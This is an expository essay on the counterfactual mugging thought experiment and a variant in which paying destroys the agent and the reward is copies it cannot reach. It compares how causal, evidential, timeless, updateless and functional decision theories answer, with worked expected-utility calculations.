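# Counterfactual mugging when paying destroys the agent and the reward is copies it cannot reach

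## What is counterfactual mugging, and how does the self-destruction variant differ?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It first appeared in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted in March 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. After a coin toss, an agent must decide whether to give something up for a reward it would have received only if the coin had landed the other way. Averaged over both possible outcomes of the toss, agents who would pay do better than agents who wouldn't. In 2010 a commenter on the forum proposed a harsher version, in which paying means the agent is destroyed and the reward is a hundred copies of the agent in a place it can never reach.

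### Nesov's problem

The offer comes from Omega, a stock character in these thought experiments who predicts people's choices very accurately and never lies. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100 from you. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Your answer now affects only whether you lose $100.

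Nesov grants that paying looks absurd from where you stand. He then moves the point of view back to before the toss, when heads and tails were equally likely. An agent who would refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin. An agent who would pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

This is a simple expected utility calculation. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Nesov uses dollar amounts in place of utilities. The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) gives the same sum in general form, as 0.5·U(−$100) + 0.5·U(+$10,000) > 0. The self-destruction variant needs the general form because the agent's loss has no dollar value.

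The same post also raises the question of where the 0.5s come from. They are the agent's prior probabilities, the ones it held before the observation in question. Once Omega has spoken, the agent knows that the coin landed tails. Ordinarily it would then update, which here means dropping the branches (ways the coin could land, with all that follows from each) that an observation rules out before comparing actions. With the heads branch gone, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent should keep its money. The same agent, with the same values, therefore gets different answers depending on whether it updates before calculating expected value.

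Strictly speaking, the $4,950 is the value of a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Nesov's agent has only two policies to choose from because it prepares for only one observation, Omega's request after tails. A reader in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Another commenter listed the four policies for answering "give" or "don't give" to each predictor, and discarded the two that give money to No-mega for no reason. With Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better if *p* is below about 0.33. (The commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, by setting the price at a tenth of the prize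 instead of a hundredth.) The value of a policy therefore depends on the prior, a complication Nesov avoids by describing only one predictor.

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts correctly with probability *q*, a payer expects 0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − $50, while a refuser expects 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $10,000 from Omega's mistakes. Paying has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above 0.505, so a predictor barely better than chance is enough. This suggests that people who balk at the problem object to something other than Omega's accuracy.

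Several of Nesov's conditions remove easy reasons for paying. A person who knew about the deal in advance could bind herself to it. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if Omega asks and she refuses, so refusing on tails costs ten times as much as paying. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* (2023), people generally agree that an agent who can precommit should do so, and they disagree only about an agent who didn't. Nesov's agent couldn't precommit, because it learns about the game and the tails result at the same moment. It will also never meet Omega again, so it can't pay in the hope of a reward next time.

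One commenter's everyday version helps show why these conditions matter. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably say you should pay him back, and one reply agreed. Others pointed out that you have a long friendship with Bob to look after, and that nothing in the story makes the prize conditional on your willingness to repay him, so he might have given you the winnings anyway. In counterfactual mugging, you have no friendship with Omega to look after, and it gives the $10,000 only to people who would have paid.

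In a postscript, Nesov adds a last condition that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming share of quantum worlds. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If Omega tossed a quantum coin, an agent who paid could tell herself that another version of her, in an equally real branch, had just received $10,000. With Nesov's coin, practically no version of her gets the money, and the 0.5 in the sum describes only what she didn't know before the toss.

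### The question about self-destruction

The harsher version appeared in the comments under Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). The year before, Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent picks the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it then observes. The post is mostly about why humans can do philosophy at all, but Dai also remarks that a machine built to maximise expected utility by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, could not work out that such updating is wrong in some situations. A reader asked, among other questions, when updating would ever be wrong.

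The first attempt at an answer was a tentative link to an essay on Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a predictor, by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Somebody objected that Yudkowsky doesn't call updating a mistake there and, if anything, holds the opposite. Someone then replied more bluntly that Bayesian updating is a mistake in counterfactual mugging, and that Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory (TDT) gets the problem wrong because it updates.

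Two comments address this. One of them, a single sentence that received no replies, is the only source of the self-destruction variant. Its writer asked whether "extremal counterfactual mugging" requires the same answer as counterfactual mugging. In this variant, the agent's self-destruction replaces the $100 payment, and the creation of 100 copies of the agent outside its light cone replaces the $10,000 reward.

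The other comment asked whether the view about updating was so uncontroversial on LessWrong that Dai could assume it. This comment did get a reply, which is easy to mistake for an answer to the nearby question about destruction. The respondent didn't think the view was particularly controversial. They acknowledged "a question of whether humans retain preference about counterfactual worlds", but said that in decision theory not updating was strictly superior, because it lets an agent make decisions it otherwise couldn't.

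The reservation about preferences may be the most important remark in the exchange. Suppose that a person, on learning that the coin landed tails, stops caring about the counterfactual world, the one in which it landed heads. Then the $10,000 no longer matters to her, and a proof that not updating earns more on average won't persuade her, because the average includes winnings she has stopped wanting. The respondent raised this about the view on updating in general, without mentioning death, but it seems much more pressing when she would have to give up her life.

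The discussion then moved away from the copies and did not return to them. The person who had asked about controversy defended TDT, arguing that it tells an agent what to do given its beliefs, so any updating happens before the theory applies, and that the agent can still count the winning side of the coin when it evaluates its own decision procedure. They also asked whether, if updating does fail in this one case, one should drop it altogether. The commenter who had linked the Newcomb essay admitted to answering from gut feeling, and added that one can always construct a thought experiment whose rules make it best not to update.

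The variant's original name is easily confused with "Extremely Counterfactual Mugging", a different problem that a user called Bongo posted in February 2011.

### What changes

The 2010 comment replaces only the two stakes in Nesov's set-up, so the honest predictor, the fair coin, the lack of a chance to precommit and the postscript presumably carry over. The outcomes are as follows.

| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads |
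|---|---|---|
| Standard problem, agent accepts | loses $100 | receives $10,000 |
| Standard problem, agent refuses | keeps its $100 | receives nothing |
| Self-destruction variant, agent accepts | ceases to exist, and there are no copies | lives on, and 100 copies exist outside its light cone |
| Self-destruction variant, agent refuses | lives on | lives on, and there are no copies |

Someone who pays Omega $100 loses a little money but carries on with her life. She can regret the payment, or tell herself that she is the kind of person who comes out ahead in such games, and later gambles may go better for her. An agent who accepts in the self-destruction variant is destroyed, so it can't reflect on its choice or take any later gambles.

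The variant changes the reward just as much, though less conspicuously. On heads, Nesov's agent receives $10,000. The variant's agent receives nothing. Its life continues as it would have anyway, and it has only Omega's word that a hundred others like it now exist somewhere. If existing is a benefit, it goes to the copies. Whether the agent itself gains anything depends on whether it cares that they exist, and people may well not. *MWI, copies and probability*, another LessWrong post, reports the results of asking readers how much they valued extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with. The overwhelming opinion was that such copies had little value, whether they ran in perfect lockstep with the original or were only statistically identical to it.

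The sum for the variant has the same form as before, 0.5·U(100 copies) − 0.5·U(own survival), but the commenter gave no value for either term. In the standard problem, everybody agrees that the sum is positive, and the dispute is over whether an agent who has already seen tails should still act on it. In the variant, people who agree about updating could still disagree about whether the sum is positive.

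### Two ways of being out of reach

An agent's light cone, as used here, is the part of space and time with which it could exchange signals travelling no faster than light. Anything outside the light cone can't affect the agent or be affected by it, but may still be real. A person in a galaxy too distant to exchange signals with us is as real as a person next door.

The heads branch in Nesov's problem is out of reach because it didn't happen, not because it is far away. If the coin is deterministic and landed tails, nobody anywhere received the $10,000.

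In the self-destruction variant, Omega creates no copies if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent does. The phrase "outside of agent's light cone" describes where the copies would have been if the coin had landed heads. An agent who accepts on tails therefore dies, and nothing in the actual world offsets the loss. The offer is easy to misread as a trade in which the agent's destruction on tails brings a hundred copies to life in some distant region. An agent who valued distant copies highly enough could accept that trade without having any view about updating.

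A person can care about what is distant without caring about what didn't happen, or the reverse. She might care a great deal about people whom no signal of hers will ever reach, because they are real and their lives can go well or badly, yet be indifferent to how a coin might have landed. Or she might pay the $100 without hesitation, because she still counts the winnings on heads, yet feel nothing about copies she would never have met. If the expected sum is an agent's only reason for accepting, she needs both attitudes in the variant, whereas in the standard problem she only needs to be willing to count the heads branch.

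Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning when the only benefit is counterfactual. The 2010 question, which builds on one's answer to Nesov's, is whether an agent that would hand over the $100 must also agree to its own destruction, or can consistently refuse.

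## What do the main decision theories recommend?

A decision theory is a rule for turning an agent's beliefs and values into a choice. The theories below all recommend maximising expected utility, and they agree about most everyday decisions. They differ in which probabilities they use to calculate expected utility, and that difference determines whether they recommend accepting Omega's offer.

Applying a formula to the self-destruction variant requires assigning values to the outcomes. Let the agent's survival be worth 1, its destruction 0, and the existence of each unreachable copy *c*. The value of *c* is 1 if the agent cares about a copy's existence as much as its own survival, and 0 if it doesn't care about copies. We leave *c* as a variable because people disagree about its value.

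### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write its rule as choosing the act *a* with the highest value of

E[U | do(*a*), obs].

Here E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar, and obs is what the agent has observed. The expression do(*a*), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the agent imagines an outside intervention setting its act to *a*. This intervention changes only what the act influences.

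In both problems the agent has observed tails. Omega has already made its prediction, so the agent can't change it now. In the standard problem, accepting is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. In the variant, accepting is worth 0 and refusing is worth 1. The value of *c* doesn't affect the comparison, because nothing the agent can do after tails causes a copy to exist.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Its formula has no do(…):

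E[U | *a*, obs].

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by how good the news would be if the agent learned that it had taken that action. EDT usually gives the same answer as causal decision theory (CDT), but not in Newcomb's problem. There, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. A CDT agent takes both boxes because their contents are already settled, while an EDT agent takes only the opaque one because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

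An EDT agent that has conditioned on tails refuses Omega's offer. Accepting is excellent evidence that Omega predicted acceptance, but Omega rewards predicted acceptance only on heads. After tails, that evidence adds nothing to the value of accepting, so the agent compares −$100 with $0 or, in the version where paying destroys it, 0 with 1.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar failure in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An EDT agent that can see the million takes both boxes, because it no longer learns anything about the contents from its choice. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the box empty. A CDT or EDT agent can expect about $11,000, while one that had bound itself in advance to leave the $1,000 behind could expect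 $990,010. Both would bind themselves beforehand if they could, but Nesov's agent doesn't have that chance.

### Timeless decision theory, and an argument about it

Timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal approach but changes what the agent takes itself to be deciding. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, represents the decision-maker as a computation. The same computation may also run elsewhere, for instance inside a predictor's model of the agent. In an earlier post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), he gives a rule that amounts to choosing the act *a* with the highest value of

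Σ U(*o*) × P(this computation yields *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe).

The sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, and *A* □→ *B* means "if *A* were true, *B* would be true". In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent takes only the opaque box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same computation the agent is carrying out.

A TDT agent can likewise treat Omega's prediction as depending on its own choice. But it takes as given that the coin landed tails, and after tails no prediction leads to a reward. On this reading, the agent refuses to pay in both problems.

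Yudkowsky didn't like this result. In July 2009 he posted *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which includes a counterfactual mugging with $1,000 to pay and $1 million to win. He thought paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning that an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that recommended paying. By the time Omega asks, the agent already knows it won't get the million. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, but he couldn't say formally how a choice made in one state of knowledge should depend on the choice the agent would make in another. A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that TDT would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of those still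 open.

Some people thought TDT could be made to pay. When a reader asked about this in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), one person replied that TDT was underspecified, and that Nesov claimed it could be set up by hand to pay but others were sceptical. Another replied that the consensus was that counterfactual mugging is a pretty good argument for UDT over TDT, but wished somebody would work out formally which problems the two theories agree on.

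In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging: Alien Abduction Edition*, one participant claimed that a TDT agent would agree to anything a UDT agent would, given a suitable dependency graph (a diagram of what affects what). A second participant asked for a graph that would make the TDT agent pay Omega. The first answered that the graph couldn't show only what was real. It would have to show what the agent cared about, explicitly including the counterfactual world. The second replied that this just changes the agent's utility function, and that making one theory imitate another this way isn't interesting. The first thought a natural enough translation between two theories could still be informative, but granted that UDT had an advantage because it doesn't need the graph to be supplied as part of the problem.

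The sceptic seems to be right. In the self-destruction variant, a TDT agent with an ordinary graph compares 0 with 1. If whoever draws the graph adds the heads world with a weight of one half, *c* enters the comparison and the agent may accept, but TDT's formula doesn't itself supply the heads world.

### Choosing a policy

Dai posted his own answer, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), less than a month after Yudkowsky's list. It presents UDT from the point of view of a program that knows its own source code, S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It has preferences about how various world-programs run. Each world-program is a candidate description of its universe, and some call S as a subroutine. For each possible Y, the program estimates how the world-programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns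 the output with the highest expected utility. It never discards the worlds that X rules out or rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a few lines of Python. (Dai's agent pays on heads, but the faces are switched here to match Nesov.) The agent starts with $100. In the tails world, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S pays. In the heads world, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay. With a perfect Omega, paying comes out $4,950 ahead on average, as in Nesov's calculation.

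Under Dai's condition, a UDT agent may ignore a world if that world never calls the agent's program, S, with the current input and is logically independent of what S returns. The heads world meets the first requirement, since nobody there asks for $100, but fails the second because Omega's prediction depends on what S would return. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues that the decision logically affects both universes, which have equal weight, so learning that you are in the tails universe makes no difference.

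UDT agents still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white ones, and states the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score is to report the share of red balls among those left. An agent following it says 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after drawing a red ball, as a Bayesian would. The policy makes the agent's acts depend on what it observes, but its observations don't change the weights it used to choose the policy.

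The 2009 rule picked an output for one input at a time. In 2010 Dai changed this so that the agent picks the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule as a formula. For every mapping *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where E ranges over the ways the world-programs might run and M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements *f*. It finds the best mapping, *f*\*, before it uses any input, and on receiving X it simply returns *f*\*(X). Omega's offer involves only one relevant input, so both versions of UDT give the same answer.

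UDT is rather heavy machinery for a coin toss. Benya Fallenstein's simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) is a stripped-down version that leaves out the source code and needs only the following:

- a set of possible worlds ω, with a prior probability P(ω) for each
- the situations in which the agent might have to act, and the acts available in each
- the policies π, each of which assigns an act to every situation
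- an outcome function *o*(ω, π), which gives the result in world ω if the agent's policy is π
- a utility function *u* over outcomes

The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(ω) × *u*(*o*(ω, π)).

In counterfactual mugging, the worlds are heads and tails, and the only situation is the one in which Omega announces tails and asks for the money. The outcome function accounts for Omega's prediction. If π is the policy of paying, then *o*(heads, π) is "receives $10,000", even though the agent never has to do anything in the heads world. The formalism doesn't record which situations arise in which worlds, so it has no step at which the agent could exclude the heads world.

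*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this approach policy selection. It gives the example of a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy trading agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He will only release the virus if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so he releases it. An agent that selects the best policy would refuse. The blackmailer predicts this perfectly and doesn't release the virus, so the agent never incurs the loss that refusing would bring. Nesov's agent, however, does lose $100 when the coin lands tails, which happens half the time.

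Soares and Fallenstein describe two ideas behind UDT: policy selection, and treating the agent's choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places, much as in TDT. They show why the second idea matters by letting the blackmailer work from a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. The policy the agent adopts now has no causal effect on how that old copy behaves, so an agent that selects policies by their causal effects still pays him. A UDT agent refuses because it expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does. Nesov doesn't say how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega's evidence is an old record of the agent, purely causal policy selection presumably isn't enough to make the agent accept.

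Counterfactual mugging can arise without a predictor as exotic as Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) present a card game that they consider equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she is the sort of person who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent in Alice's place hides a low card, accepting the 25-cent loss because the same policy would have reduced its loss if the card had been high.

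The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive decision theory in 2010, and Soares and Fallenstein describe it as similar to Dai's theory. In SUDT's notation, the agent performs the act that belongs to the policy with the highest Σ P(ω) × *u*(*o*(ω, π)), where P is the agent's credences before it receives any evidence. If its initial credence in heads is one half, cohesive decision theory gives the same answers as UDT in both of Omega's problems. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Meacham also bans policies that would falsify the prediction. In some versions of the transparent-box problem, for example, an agent could decide to take one box if and only if the million is missing, and then the predictor would always be wrong. The ban is unnecessary for Omega's offers, because Omega predicts only how the agent would respond to one particular announcement, and it can be right about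 that whatever the agent's policy is.

### Functional decision theory, and why the observation has to go

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed after TDT, tells an agent to choose the way it would like all instances of its decision function to behave. MacDermott and colleagues turn this into choosing the policy π with the highest value of

E[U | do(π)],

calculated in a model that includes logical as well as physical dependence. A twin running the same source code, for example, counts as depending on the agent's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves have the agent choose only its output for the current observation, but MacDermott and colleagues warn against confusing this with updating, and with only one observation in play it makes no difference here.

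Compared with the formula for CDT, do(*a*) has become do(π), and obs has disappeared. It would be natural to think that the switch from acts to policies is what makes an agent accept, with the missing observation as a technicality. But consider an agent that evaluates policies and still conditions on what it has seen:

E[U | do(π), tails].

Given tails, the policy of accepting when Omega announces tails gets the agent destroyed, so its value is 0. The policy of refusing has a value of 1. This is the same comparison as under CDT. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which, after conditioning on the observation, choosing a policy differs from choosing an act.

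Dropping the observation while still choosing between acts doesn't help a causal agent either. Let *r* be the probability that Omega predicted acceptance, which the agent's act can't affect. The heads branch is then worth 1 + 100*rc* whatever the agent does. Accepting is worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 100*rc*),

and refusing is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 100*rc*).

The terms containing *c* cancel, so refusing is better by 0.5 however much the agent values its copies. The agent has to make both changes together to act as it would have committed itself to act. MacDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Newcomb-like problems in general.

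MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by whether the agent updates and by whether it reasons evidentially, causally or logically. This yields six theories, including a few that hardly anyone defends. An "updateful" FDT agent, which respects logical dependence but conditions on its observations, cooperates with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but takes both when the boxes are transparent. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in either version but defects against its twin. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss counterfactual mugging, but their formulas carry over to it, and again, whether the agent pays depends on whether it updates. TDT went wrong because its agent still conditioned on the coin, even though Yudkowsky had made the agent's choice count wherever the computation runs.

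The FDT formula has a well-known gap. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that its decision function returns some output, even though that supposition may be mathematically false. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that they don't explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition. MacDermott and colleagues agree that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of UDT that instead goes through the outcomes from best to worst until it finds a formal proof that some policy leads to one of them. This works on their blackmail cases but has difficulty when the outcome depends partly on chance. The gap matters little with a perfect Omega, because Nesov tells the reader what follows from each policy.

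### How much the copies have to be worth

For an updateless agent, the self-destruction variant has two worlds, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and two policies.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | 0 | 1 + 100*c* | 0.5 + 50*c* |

The bottom right entry is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 100*c*). Accepting is better when 0.5 + 50*c* is greater than 1, that is, when

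*c* > 0.01.

For accepting to be the better policy, the hundred copies together have to be worth more to the agent than its own survival. If *c* is 1, accepting is worth 50.5 and refusing is worth 1, so the agent accepts. If *c* is 0, accepting is worth only 0.5, and even an updateless agent refuses, because it would be taking a one in two chance of death in return for nothing it values. Whether UDT or FDT tells an agent to accept its own destruction therefore depends on *c*, which none of the formulas above specifies because they all take the utility function as given.

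At *c* = 1, the variant is the standard problem in different units. In the standard problem, the policy of accepting has an expected gain of $4,950, or 49.5 times the $100 at stake. In the variant, the expected gain is 50.5 − 1 = 49.5 times the value of the agent's survival. The 2010 commenter may have picked a hundred copies to preserve Nesov's 100-to-1 ratio of reward to loss.

The threshold of 0.01, a hundredth of a life, is low enough that the LessWrong readers who said extra copies had little value to them may still value a copy above it. Someone who puts *c* at 0.02 would probably say that she doesn't care much about copies, yet by the prior, accepting is worth 1.5 to her and refusing is worth 1. But the calculation assumes that every copy adds the same value. If they don't, *c* has to be the average over all hundred. A person who would value one copy at half her own survival and the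 other ninety-nine at nothing has an average *c* of 0.005 and should refuse.

An agent that updates on tails compares only the value of paying, 0, with the value of refusing, 1, however large *c* is.

### When Omega makes mistakes

Now let Omega predict correctly with probability *q*, whichever way the agent is disposed. Nothing changes on tails. On heads, an agent who would accept gets its copies only if Omega has read it correctly, and an agent who would refuse gets them if Omega has made a mistake. By the prior, accepting is worth

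0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 100*qc*) = 0.5 + 50*qc*,

and refusing is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 100(1 − *q*)*c*) = 1 + 50(1 − *q*)*c*.

As long as *q* is above 0.5, accepting is better when

*c* > 1 / (100(2*q* − 1)).

| Omega's accuracy, *q* | Accept if *c* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0102 |
| 0.9 | 0.0125 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.505 | 1 |

If Omega mispredicts one agent in ten, the threshold for *c* rises only slightly. An agent with *c* = 1 breaks even when Omega's accuracy is 0.505, the same as in the standard problem. At an accuracy of 0.5, Omega is only guessing, and no value of *c* is high enough to make paying worthwhile.

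The quantity 2*q* − 1 is the probability that Omega predicts acceptance from an agent who would accept, minus the probability that it predicts acceptance from one who would refuse. Dai refers to this difference in *Towards a New Decision Theory* when he writes that paying must make the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". In the variant, the margin must exceed 1/(100*c*). This condition also applies when Omega is wrong more often about one kind of agent than the other. If it recognises everyone who would accept but mistakes half of the refusers for accepters, the margin is 0.5, so *c* must exceed 0.02.

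It is less clear how an agent would work out *q* for itself. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. They can draw the diagram the agent ought to use, in which the opponent's move depends on the agent's algorithm plus some noise, but they know of no general method for producing such diagrams. The problem is harder still when the predictor uses a rough model that doesn't refer to the agent's algorithm. So the gap in FDT and UDT that was harmless with a perfect Omega matters here. The 0.9 in the table is stipulated, but a real agent would have to estimate how strongly its choice is related to the predictor's guess.

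With a fair coin and a perfectly reliable Omega, the theories give these answers.

| Theory | What the agent chooses between | Conditions on tails? | Standard problem | Self-destruction variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | acts | yes | refuse | refuse |
| EDT | acts | yes | refuse | refuse |
| TDT | outputs of its computation | yes, on the usual reading | refuse, though some dispute this | refuse, with the same dispute |
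| Updateful FDT | acts, with logical effects | yes | refuse | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | policies | no | accept, if the policy causally affects Omega's prediction | accept if *c* > 0.01, on the same condition |
| Updateless EDT | policies | no | accept | accept if *c* > 0.01 |
| UDT and SUDT | policies | no | accept | accept if *c* > 0.01 |
| FDT | policies, with logical effects | no | accept | accept if *c* > 0.01 |
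| Cohesive decision theory | policies | no | accept | accept if *c* > 0.01 |

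## Do the reasons for paying survive when the payer is destroyed?

The theories that recommend accepting all leave the tails result out of their calculations. An agent that has just heard Omega announce tails may well ask why it should ignore that result too. Writers on counterfactual mugging have offered several reasons, but they worked them out for a payment of $100, which most people can easily lose. Some of these reasons depend on the payment being small more than they appear to.

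### Playing many times

Paying looks most sensible if Omega keeps coming back. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* said that paying is a lot less unintuitive in an iterated game. Each round is worth $4,950 on average to someone who pays, and a single win covers a hundred losses. Over ten rounds she loses money only if every toss lands tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. If Omega takes her current choice into account when making later predictions, even a CDT agent has a reason to pay, because paying today causes rewards later.

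Nesov excludes this reason by making the deal unique. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, a defender of paying tried to bring it back by arguing that every game is in a sense iterated, because an agent has to learn how to reason and handles a new problem by generalising from similar ones. On this view, an agent that refuses Omega a few times before it settles on paying is like any learner who makes some early mistakes. Chris Leong, who wanted a justification for paying when the offer comes only once, objected that letting an agent refuse a few times sounded a lot like saying it's reasonable not to pay. The defender agreed, but added that any behaviour is reasonable in a pure one-shot case, where the agent has had no chance to learn.

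In the self-destruction variant, repetition does much less for the accepter. Suppose, as a worked example, that Omega returns every day for as long as the agent exists, and never makes the offer to the copies. An agent that always accepts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. It can expect slightly under one heads before its first tails, so on average its policy brings slightly under a hundred copies into existence. After *N* rounds, always accepting is worth

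2^(−*N*) + 100*c* × (1 − 2^(−*N*)),

and always refusing is worth 1. Accepting comes out ahead when *c* is above 0.01, whatever *N* is. In the standard problem, playing repeatedly turns a gamble into a near-certain profit. Here it leaves the threshold where it was and turns a one in two chance of death into a near-certainty.

Learning from other people's experience wouldn't help much either. Someone who watched many agents play would see about half of the accepters disappear, while the other half and all the refusers survived. She would see no reward for accepting, since nobody can observe the copies, and would have only Omega's word that it had ever benefited anyone.

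The defender had also suggested writing some simple programs, letting an infallible Omega simulate them, and seeing which ways of deciding do best. This was a reply to someone who thought advice was pointless for agents whose choices Omega can foresee perfectly. The proposal concerned Newcomb's problem, but it also works for standard counterfactual mugging. If half the tosses land heads, a hundred payers finish $495,000 ahead in total, and a hundred refusers break even. In the variant, a hundred accepters leave behind 50 originals and 5,000 copies, while a hundred refusers leave 100 originals. The experiment wouldn't settle how to count these survivors, and the winner depends on the count. Accepters win by 5,050 to 100 if every surviving program counts equally, and lose by 50 to 100 if only originals count.

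### Rewriting oneself in advance

A better-known argument requires only one offer. Suppose a CDT agent learns today that Omega will toss its coin tomorrow, and the agent can rewrite itself before Omega makes its prediction. Becoming an agent that pays is worth $4,950 to it, so it will rewrite itself. An EDT agent will do the same. By either theory's own standard, then, the agent should stop following that theory, at least for this problem.

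CDT agents want their future selves to pay Omega if the coin lands tails, but when it does land tails they don't pay, although they have learned nothing that the plan hadn't allowed for. The defender of paying criticized this by comparing it to a trip to the grocery store. It isn't irrational to set out for the store and turn back on learning that it's closed. But it would be odd to plan on going even if the store was closed, and then turn back on learning that it was.

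A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* made much the same point about character. If Omega told you that it would have given you $10,000, but had simulated you and found that you would have refused to pay $100, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, this situation is as likely as being asked for the $100, so you should want to be that sort of person, and wanting this commits you to paying when asked. Someone objected that the two situations are no longer equally likely, because Omega has already tossed the coin.

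Leong sharpened this objection by comparing counterfactual mugging to Newcomb's problem. A person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as though she had committed herself to it, learns that she was that sort of person and that the million is inside. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, once the coin has landed tails she would prefer not to have been committed to paying, and if she keeps her money, she learns that she wasn't.

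Philosophers have argued about a general form of this dispute. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed agents who reach disaster one step at a time by following standard decision theory, because they can't bind themselves to a course of action. They held that this doesn't count against the theory, since rational agents who lack that ability can be exploited in certain situations. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Anyone who accepts the defence can also say that an agent that refuses Omega chose correctly, even though it would have bound itself to pay if it could.

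Leong also doubted that the argument would work for larger losses. He wrote that it might persuade someone to part with $100, but maybe not to submit to torture. Suppose that Omega wants to cut off your hand, and would have saved your life on heads if you were willing to lose the hand on tails. Most people would be very tempted to keep the hand. The defender answered by imagining someone who is willing to risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same. One day you can save their life by sacrificing your hand. The defender called this a good deal, because your life could have been the one at stake. Leong replied that this won't persuade an agent who is selfish towards its counterfactual selves.

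In the self-destruction variant, an agent that expects the offer tomorrow compares 0.5 + 50*c* with 1, so it will only rewrite itself to accept if *c* is above 0.01. Below that value, a CDT agent planning ahead wants its future self to refuse, which its future self would do anyway. The argument therefore gives an agent that doesn't care about copies no reason to accept or to be dissatisfied with CDT in this case.

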